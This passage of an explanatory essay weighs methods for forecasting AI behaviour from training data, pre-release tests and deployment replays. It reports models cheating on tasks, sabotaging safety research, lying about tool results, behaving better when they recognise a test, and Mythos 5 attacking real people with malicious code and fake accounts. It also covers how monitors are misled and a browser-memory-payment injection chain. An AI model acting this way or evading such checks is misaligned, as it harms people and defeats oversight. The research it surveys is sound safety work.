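A year later Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, part of that model's training covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, and Anthropic dropped it from the next model, Opus 4.8, after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, note that Anthropic discovered this after deployment. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8, finds the model more honest but somewhat worse in adversarial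 situations, probably because Anthropic removed this training.

### Forecasts from inside the model

Some researchers think they can foresee side effects by examining how a model represents the training data. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Chen and colleagues (2025) used these to find what they call persona vectors. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

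*v* = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

The result is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can monitor whether a model moves along it during use, or screen training data for examples that point the same way. But someone has to name the trait first. A developer might screen a dataset for malice or flattery, but would probably not think to check a list of birds for associations with the 19th century.

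Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before fine-tuning a model on a harmful dataset, they averaged its activations on that data and measured how far various questions lay from the average. After fine-tuning, the model tended to answer questions more maliciously the closer they were to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking, and 0 would be no relationship.

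This is a strong regularity, though the reported result is for whichever layer of the network performed best. The distance helps to predict which questions a harmful dataset will affect, but it doesn't show whether the dataset is harmful, which a developer would also want to know. A harmless dataset has an average too, and some questions will be close to it.

The same paper gives reasons to doubt that one internal direction can represent misalignment in general. Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. When Li and colleagues removed that model's own misalignment direction, the rate fell to 1.3%, but when they instead removed the direction found in a model trained on insecure code, it rose to 15.3%. A monitor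 built from one model's direction could therefore fail to detect misalignment in another.

Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could also change the answers a great deal, and distance did not predict how. Li and colleagues fitted a direction that did better than distance, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but they fitted it to the answers of models that had already been fine-tuned. A developer who wants a warning before training would not have those answers.

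Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, attempt a forecast without any training. They average the activations *h* of a dataset and add a multiple of them to the model's own activations *a* while it answers test questions:

*a*′ = *a* + *α* × *h*

The modified model's answers are the forecast. The datasets did not mention what they promoted, and neither a keyword search nor a language model that read the data found anything wrong. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named each favourite.

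| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. On average the forecasts are off by about 40 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would be off by 46. Wang and colleagues also chose *α* by taking the best result from a range of values, which is possible only when the right answer is already known. The method took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning the model, so for a dataset this small a developer may prefer to fine-tune the model and measure the result.

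Another approach is to train a model to predict the effects of its own fine-tuning. In *Training model to predict its own generalization*, Tianyi Qiu fine-tuned copies of a model on many different kinds of bad advice, then trained the model to predict from a few examples how such copies would answer questions on other subjects. With 4 billion parameters, the model beat simpler methods on kinds of advice it had not seen, but with half a billion it did not. Qiu points out that these cases are fairly easy, since anyone who has noticed the pattern can extend it to other bad advice. He wanted to test the method on side effects that people can't predict, but could not reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

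### Thousands of surprising datasets

Ye and colleagues have since used an automated search to find small datasets, of about 150 examples each, that look like ordinary training data but cause a chosen behaviour in models trained on them. The eight behaviours included resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. The search produced 6,575 datasets, whereas earlier work had found only dozens.

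Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then read some of the datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. They made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. Most datasets caused several behaviours, so a random guess was right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks because about 67% of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown, and GPT-5.6 often gave that answer. A participant who always gave it would have beaten the researchers without reading anything. If only the behaviour the search aimed for counts as correct, random guessing scores 12.5%, the researchers 21% and GPT-5.6 57%. GPT-5.6 still has a large advantage, so the data contained some of the information needed to predict the behaviour.

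These datasets are also harder than the ones a developer would normally encounter, because the search favoured those whose effects AI judges failed to predict. A poor score here doesn't mean that researchers would do as badly with an ordinary collection of customer-service replies. But the participants also had an advantage that no developer has, because they chose from a list of eight behaviours.

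The side effects often carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues found the datasets using a model of 1.7 billion parameters, and 82% of them also changed the behaviour of a model eight times as large. This suggests that fine-tuning a small model first, which takes little compute, could be a useful precaution. That precaution would not have worked for insecure code, though, because the effect was weakest in the weakest models. Side effects that AI judges failed to predict were also less likely to carry over. Of the datasets whose effect every AI judge missed, 53% affected all five of the other models tested, compared with 84% of those whose effect the judges predicted correctly.

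Some effects did not recur when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same model again. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similar fragility in emergent misalignment. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses. With lengths equalised, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. A forecaster who had carefully read the content of the examples could still have missed the effect of response length.

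Other studies have found more predictable effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment mostly increased steadily as the model's loss on the harmful data fell. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compared six artificial tasks and found that misalignment spread further from tasks the model had already learned well. Both patterns are useful to someone who already knows the data are harmful.

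### Has the gap closed?

The insecure code result seems to have surprised researchers mostly because they did not know such an effect existed. Once they knew, they could soon predict it for closely related datasets, and they reproduced it with datasets of bad medical, financial and sporting advice built for that purpose. But the later result with bird names surprised the same team that had discovered emergent misalignment, so knowing about one kind of side effect did not prepare them for another.

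Knowing the mechanism has not always led to a reliable remedy either. Developers can mix harmful examples with many good ones, or add good training afterwards, and the model will then pass most tests. Evans's team tried mixing, using a set of recipes that were poisonous only if they contained seafood. The resulting model recommended freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question specified the maritime industry. Almost any test that didn't mention the sea would have supported a forecast that the good recipes would dilute the effect.

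Researchers could test whether forecasting is improving by withholding whole kinds of dataset. They would develop a method on some kinds, such as bad advice and outdated vocabulary, and record its forecasts for the others before anyone trained a model on them. They would then repeat this, developing the method on more kinds each time. If accuracy on the withheld kinds kept rising, the surprises would reflect a gap in knowledge that research can close. If accuracy rose only on the kinds used to develop the method, each new kind of dataset would remain a risk, much as Landgrebe and Smith would expect. Ye and colleagues have extended their collection to 18 behaviours, which makes a first version of this test possible.

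The test should include ordinary datasets with no serious side effects, because false alarms could make a good method useless. Suppose that one dataset in a hundred has a serious side effect, and that a screening method correctly classifies 86% of datasets with a serious side effect and 86% of those without. Out of 1,000 datasets, it would correctly flag about 9 and wrongly flag about 139, so only about 6% of its warnings would be correct. That might be acceptable if a warning led only to an extra day of testing, but not if it meant throwing the data away.

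A forecast should also cover reward signals. Li, Wang and Ye and their colleagues all studied fine-tuning on fixed examples, whereas the flattering GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on responses it writes itself. Evans describes how Anthropic trained a Claude model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, some of which it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and then tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic used it on real code. Reading the dataset in advance gives a forecaster less information here, because the responses that cause the problem don't exist until training is under way.

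## Whether tests before release forecast behaviour after it

Once training is finished, the developer can test the model instead of inferring its behaviour from the training data. But customers will send the model many more queries than testers can, and different ones. The model may also recognise a test and behave unusually well. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to forecast what a model will do over many queries from what it does over a few. OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use by building them from real conversations.

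### From a thousand queries to a million

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this difference in scale. If every query has the same small chance *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* queries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

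If a behaviour has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring on each query, a test of 1,000 queries has only about a 1% chance of finding it, but the chance that it occurs at least once in a million queries is 99.995%.

Some real queries are more likely than others to get a harmful answer, so Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model answers it harmfully. A model picks its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. Testers can estimate the probability by sending the query many times. They can also calculate how likely the model is to write one particular harmful sentence in reply, which takes much less computing. An ordinary test would record two refused queries as equally safe, even if one is a thousand times more likely to get a harmful answer on another attempt.

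Much of the danger comes from the few riskiest queries, and a large deployment will include riskier ones than any in the test. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Testers with 1,000 queries can estimate *Q*(100) and *Q*(1,000) directly, but they have to extrapolate to get *Q*(100,000). To do this, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability *p* into a score, which rises as *p* rises:

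ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how high a river will rise once in a century, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ, then approximately

ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. At the score that only one query in *n* reaches, *S* is 1/*n*. Substituting this and turning the score back into a probability gives

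*Q*(*n*) = exp(−*C* × *n*⁻ᵏ)

where *k* = −1/*a* and *C* = exp(*b*/*a*). Since *a* is negative, *k* is positive and *Q*(*n*) grows with *n*.

The formula implies that every tenfold increase in *n* shrinks the logarithm of *Q*(*n*) by the same proportion. Suppose *Q*(100) is one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and *Q*(1,000) is one in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5, so it should shrink to 4.17 at 10,000 queries and 3.47 at 100,000, giving probabilities of about one in 15,000 and one in 3,000. The developer may not have seen any harmful answers, but can forecast that 100,000 queries will include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 3,000 attempts. Someone who found that query and sent it 3,000 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

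Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with making 19 dangerous substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% were that close and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the misses must have been wrong by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which is often so small that even a huge relative error makes no practical difference.

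The direction of the errors also matters, because underestimating the risk gives developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

They also forecast how a model would answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown across 100,000 sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points, in the cases a developer would care about most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one.

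All these results assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, but they note that attackers adapt and that users find new applications for a model. Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer to one query in 10 million, so that the chance of at least one harmful answer in a million queries is about 10%. If the company then adds a browser, and 1% of queries lead to web pages with hidden instructions that cause harm once in 1,000 times, it should expect about ten harmful answers in the next million queries, even though the forecast still holds for the other 99% of queries.

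### Replaying old conversations

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI describes a method that uses real conversations instead of invented tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a conversation that somebody had with the previous model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model, the grader, checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a tool. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations, so anyone with the data can compare the forecast with the actual rate.

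The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results are mostly about ordinary chat.

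Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. Public registration stops researchers from adjusting a forecast once they know the answer. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They report the April forecasts, which are still a fair test of the method, but nobody had them when OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

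Across the three forecast releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were roughly tenfold or larger. The simulation was also good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. When Williams and colleagues included other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user, the simulation's accuracy fell to 84%.

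But a developer can't know before release which rates will change that much, and has to act on the changes the simulation predicts. In the published figures for disallowed content, the simulation predicted 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, and 10 were in the right direction. Both wrong predictions were for GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but it rose by about a quarter.

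Comparing forecasts with the assumption that nothing will change is a more demanding test. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate overall than this assumption, but the forecasts were not. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
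| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's first forecast was almost exact, even though the rate more than tripled. In the last two rows, the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate rose. Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the new model's rate better than the old model's rate did for 11. It also did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times. So the method helps when the new model is different from the old one, but it adds errors when little has changed.

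### Where the errors came from

To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This made the users' messages exactly right, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation of the service, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in how they ran the model, which they have since corrected.

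This is encouraging, because it is easier to improve a simulation than to predict what users will ask. But the result shows only that people used GPT-5.4 in much the same way as GPT-5.2. Replacing one chat model with a better one is a small change for users compared with giving the assistant a browser for the first time. Williams and colleagues say their results are no evidence that the method would still work after such a change in what a model can do.

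Forecasts can also go out of date even when the model stays the same. The typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing its standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

Replay is also a poor way to find rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Jones and colleagues' extrapolation method could help, because it can work with queries that have not yet produced a failure. A developer could take the riskiest replayed conversations, have the model answer each of them many times, and extrapolate from the results. This would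 take more compute, and the forecast would still be for people who use the assistant as they did last month.

### The browser as a calculator

The best evidence that replay can reveal something new is a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this to the user as a search. Nobody had been looking for this behaviour before GPT-5.1 came out. Williams and colleagues later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1 and found it by having an automated system look for unfamiliar misbehaviour. The browser was an old component, but the model used it in a new way. Nobody had to list that use in advance, because ordinary questions were enough to bring it out.

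This is one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew it was there, so it is weak evidence of how many others the system would miss. It also had the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 in 100,000, and the actual rate was 21 times that. OpenAI could use replay to find the behaviour in one model, but not to predict whether it would become more or less common in a later one.

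Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could forecast a model's behaviour after release without OpenAI's private records. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of them. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though the conversations were two or three years old. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations.

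People's questions in 2023 were a rough guide to how a chatbot would misbehave in 2026, but a much worse guide to how agents would. For the six kinds of misbehaviour closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. That number is hard to reconcile with the average error factor of 3.6 they give for all misaligned behaviour, which includes the same six kinds, so the exact size of the gap is doubtful. Some gap is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two messages from the user and hardly any involve tools.

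### A tool with no past

Both methods rely on future use resembling past use, but no past conversations involve a new tool. This would matter less if there were a fixed distribution to sample from, but Landgrebe and Smith argue from non-ergodicity that no such distribution exists.

Even calls to familiar tools are difficult to replay, because an agent may make hundreds of them in one task and the results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an untested model use the live tools could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore use a second language model to simulate the tools' responses.

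They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex. To measure realism, they showed a language model two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, it would choose the simulated one half the time. At first it did so in only 11.6% of cases. The researchers then gave the simulator four aids:

- the record of what happened in the original task, so that the same tool call could get the same result
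- a copy of the program code as it was at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

With all four, the simulated ending won 49.5% of the time.

This is a good result, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the basis of the judge, and a more capable judge might notice differences that GPT-5.4 misses. Realistic simulations also do not necessarily produce accurate forecasts. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words). They also forecast rates for GPT-5.5, the next model, but did not publish its rates after release, which would show whether the forecasts were right.

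A new tool would remove part of this help. The original records and the database contain no calls to it, so its simulated responses would be guesses. These are likely to be least accurate when the tool fails unexpectedly, because nobody has yet seen how it fails. Such failures matter most because they often lead agents to misbehave. The other two aids might still work. If the tool already exists, testers can run it on a copy of the files or in a form that can't change anything.

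A new tool can change what users ask for. If the tool is a browser, testers could add it to the assistant's list of tools and replay last month's conversations to see whether the assistant opens web pages unasked, and what it does with them. But last month's users didn't ask it to book flights or read their email, because they knew it couldn't. A small trial would collect such requests, though early volunteers may use the tool differently from the people who get it later.

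### Telling a test from real use

A test can also mislead if the model detects that it is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in several ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each record as a test or real use. They also counted how often GPT-5.2 reasoned, unprompted, about the people or programs checking its work, such as what a grader would look for.

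| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for secretly pursuing other goals | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| Competition mathematics | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The usual tests were easy to recognise, mostly from their format. Recognition doesn't always matter, as the mathematics row shows. GPT-5.2 hardly ever reasoned about graders while solving those problems, but it did so most of the time in the tests for misbehaviour, where a model has something to gain by looking good. Replayed conversations don't have this problem, because a real person wrote the messages for an ordinary reason.

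Agents can get clues from their surroundings as well as from their instructions. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. AISI found that the agent still worked out the organisation's name and the identity of one of its operators. A simulation of a new tool would have to be free of such clues too.

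Recognising a test is only a problem for forecasting if it changes behaviour. There is little direct evidence on this for most models, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening sentence in the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%. An estimate of Fable 5.2's cheating based on runs with the sentence would have been about five times too low for runs without it. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task and one added sentence, so the size of the effect elsewhere could be quite different.

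Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models, and reported that awareness of being tested appeared to affect a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

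The objection is serious for anyone who wants a forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of audits. Its real rate would be 45% if it behaved well in another 43% only because it knew about the test, but zero if it misbehaved in the 2% only because it thought nothing was real. A forecaster who knows only how often awareness affects the model's choices can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

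### The institute replays its own incident

The excuse that nothing was real came up in July 2026, in the cybersecurity test for which AISI had deliberately given agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports this in 9 of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real harm resulted.

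Mythos 5 had reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it attacked only because it believed this, the test would overstate the danger in ordinary use, where the model would have no reason to think people were simulated. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by recreating the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 again often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less common. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

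The replays were simulations, so Mythos 5 may have been right not to believe what the prompt said about the target. Its answers to direct questions make this less plausible, although a model may reason differently about a question than it does in the middle of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks it is in a simulation. This seems right, because an agent that invents reasons to think its targets are unreal can do the same in ordinary use. The results also cast doubt on forecasts based on multiple-choice questions, including some by Jones and colleagues, because a model that gives the right answer about an action may take the action anyway.

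Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An improvement from training should continue in real use, but one from awareness might not. By contrast, AISI found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

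Separating the explanations is getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in a test for misalignment. Testers who looked only at the other cases would have about 20 runs out of 500. If the model behaved well in all 20, its rate of misbehaviour in such cases could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Those runs would probably also be unusual in other ways, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test.

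A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily believe that it is, and a model that wondered about this everywhere could still be predictable. If it also wondered in 96% of its real tasks, and acted accordingly, its behaviour in tests would be a good guide to its behaviour in use. Forecasters need to know how the model differs between the two settings, so OpenAI's comparison with real conversations is more informative than a rate of suspicion in tests alone.

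### Forecasting a launch

Some developers have already given their assistants browsers and memories, and may still have conversations from before and after each launch. A team could use only the earlier conversations to forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred after the launch, then check the forecasts against the later ones. This would need few resources, but the forecasters should not already know what went wrong after the launch, which could be difficult to arrange within the same company.

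A future launch could provide stronger evidence if the developer registered its forecasts and then gave the new tool to a randomly chosen half of its users, with the same model for everyone. If the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.5 for people without the tool and by a factor of 10 for people with it, the tool would have caused the extra error. If the errors were about the same in both groups, adding the tool would not have made the forecasts less accurate. The forecasts would also have to be more accurate than assuming that the old rates continue, which the forecasts for GPT-5.4 failed to achieve overall.

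Such a trial needs many conversations, because most misbehaviour is rare. If something happens 10 times in 100,000 replies, 200,000 replies from each group would contain about 20 cases, give or take 4 or 5. That is enough to detect a tenfold error but not a small one. Some misbehaviour will be possible only with the new tool. Its old rate is zero, so anyone who assumes no change would predict that it will never happen. Forecasts of these rates would be the most valuable, and OpenAI's study includes none.

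Success with one tool might not carry over to others. OpenAI's simulation regenerates a single reply from a single model. It might predict the effect of adding a new search engine but miss the effect of letting agents talk to one another, since no single reply would show an attack spreading among hundreds of agents. The trial would therefore have to cover several kinds of component.

In a trial with real users, the model is not being tested and has no reason to think it is, which is an advantage. But real people then suffer the failures. That may be acceptable when the model asks needless questions or makes false claims about a search, but not when it attacks someone's software, so developers have to rely on simulations for the worst kinds of misbehaviour. They can still check part of the forecast by varying how realistic a simulation is and whether the prompt mentions a test. If the rate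 of attacks stays the same across these versions, it is more likely to stay the same in real use.

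## What to test again when a component is added

When engineers replace one component of a working system, they normally repeat only the tests for that component and for whatever it connects to. Unit tests check each component alone, integration tests check that components work together, and system tests check the whole product. For a flight-booking program, a unit test might check that the calendar turns "next Friday" into the right date. An integration test would check that the booking component accepts that date, and a system test would check that the customer gets the right ticket. Each level relies on the one below. Once the calendar has passed its own tests, the integration test only has to check that dates pass correctly from the calendar to the booking component. Testers therefore run many unit tests, fewer integration tests and very few system tests.

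### Messages written at run time

This shortcut is hard to justify for agents, as Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mostly from US, British and NATO sources, and asked whether these would work for agents that help commanders direct operations. Relying on lower-level tests requires that a component behave in the assembled system much as it did alone, and that testers know how the components interact. In ordinary software, someone specifies the interface between two parts in advance, for example as a date format. Between two agents, the interface consists of the text the first one writes and how the second one interprets it. Testers who examined the second agent alone had to invent its input, and may never have tried anything like the messages it now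 receives.

In one of their scenarios, three agents help to plan a campaign. One works out supplies, another proposes strikes, and the third plans what intelligence to collect. Each plan could be sound on its own, and each agent could pass all its tests, yet the three plans might assume different positions for the same forces. The contradiction appears only when a lead agent combines the plans.

Memory can change an agent's behaviour even when its software stays the same. In another scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area, and each new watch officer inherits that picture. The agent's notes mix sensor reports with its own inferences from earlier reports, and they affect its later behaviour. Nothing prompts anyone to test the agent again, because the software version hasn't changed.

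Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from how agents work and did no experiments of their own. They cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which two models each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe outputs 43% of the time. Spera's theorem allows for such results, but this attacker was looking for a harmful combination, and a company assembling an assistant would not be.

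Testing only the whole system would avoid relying on the lower levels, but the results may be too noisy to interpret. Richard and colleagues report that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed effects were smaller than the random variation between runs.

### Choosing which combinations to test

An assistant with 20 optional components has 190 possible pairs of components and 1,140 possible groups of three. Adding a twenty-first component creates 20 new pairs, one with each existing component, and 190 new groups of three, one with each existing pair.

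Some faults appear only when three components are combined. An assistant with a browser and a payment tool may correctly refuse when a web page tells it to buy something. With a browser and a memory, it may save a line from a web page as a note, which is harmless by itself. With a memory and a payment tool, it may act on its notes, as its owner wants. Each pair could pass its tests, but an assistant with all three components could save a note from a stranger's web page on Monday and buy something on Friday because of it.

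Testers can check many pairs of components at once by switching several components on together. Twenty components have over a million on/off combinations, but eight tests are enough to try every pair in all four states: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Every component is off in the first test. Each is on in exactly four of the other seven, and no two components have the same set of four. Any two are therefore on together at least once, because four plus four is more than seven, and each is on at least once without the other, because their sets differ. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so the method works for up to 35 components. When a twenty-first component is added, testers give it an unused set of four tests and rerun only those four with it switched on.

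This method needs so few tests because it assumes that most faults involve only one or two components, as engineers have found in much conventional software. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated this assumption for agents. The method also assumes that a fault appears whenever its components are on together. If a pair causes a fault in only 5% of runs, testers must run each test 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing it, so the eight tests become 472 runs. On/off settings also leave out how many copies of an agent are running, which mattered in the attack on Hugging Face.

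Testers can also choose combinations by risk. They trace what the new component can read and what reads its output, then start with combinations that can do something irreversible, such as making a payment. If a new memory exchanges data only with the browser, the email tool and the payment tool, testers have three new pairs to test instead of 20, and three new triples instead of 190. But this works only if their list of connections is complete, and OpenAI's list in July was incomplete.

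Testers also sort similar cases into groups and test one from each group. In another of the military scenarios, an agent reassigns units. One reassignment moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and another removes the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who put both in the group "unit reassignments" might test only the first.

### What newer tests can show

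Researchers have proposed several kinds of test specifically for agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers and concluded that testers should examine whole trajectories, the sequences of decisions, tool calls and results that an agent produces. A trajectory test could reveal that an assistant searched its owner's private messages for a password while booking the right flight, which a check of the ticket would miss.

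Long trajectories take time to read, so testers often use another model to judge them. These judges are easy to mislead. According to Richard and colleagues, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged can increase a judge's false positives by up to 90%. Anthropic's monitor had a similar weakness when it accepted Mythos 5's written claims that nothing was real.

Trajectory tests also go out of date. Of the papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, 105 were mainly about agents' behaviour and only 14 about whether evidence stays valid over time. These numbers measure the amount of research, not its quality, but they suggest that few people are working on the problem that earlier test results may no longer hold once a component is added.

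Perturbation tests change one thing in an agent's surroundings to see whether its behaviour changes. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives an example from robotics. On standard tests, trained controllers for walking robots did about as well as simple oscillators that ignored the robots' sensors. But when the sensors became noisy, the trained controllers got much worse, while the oscillators kept working.

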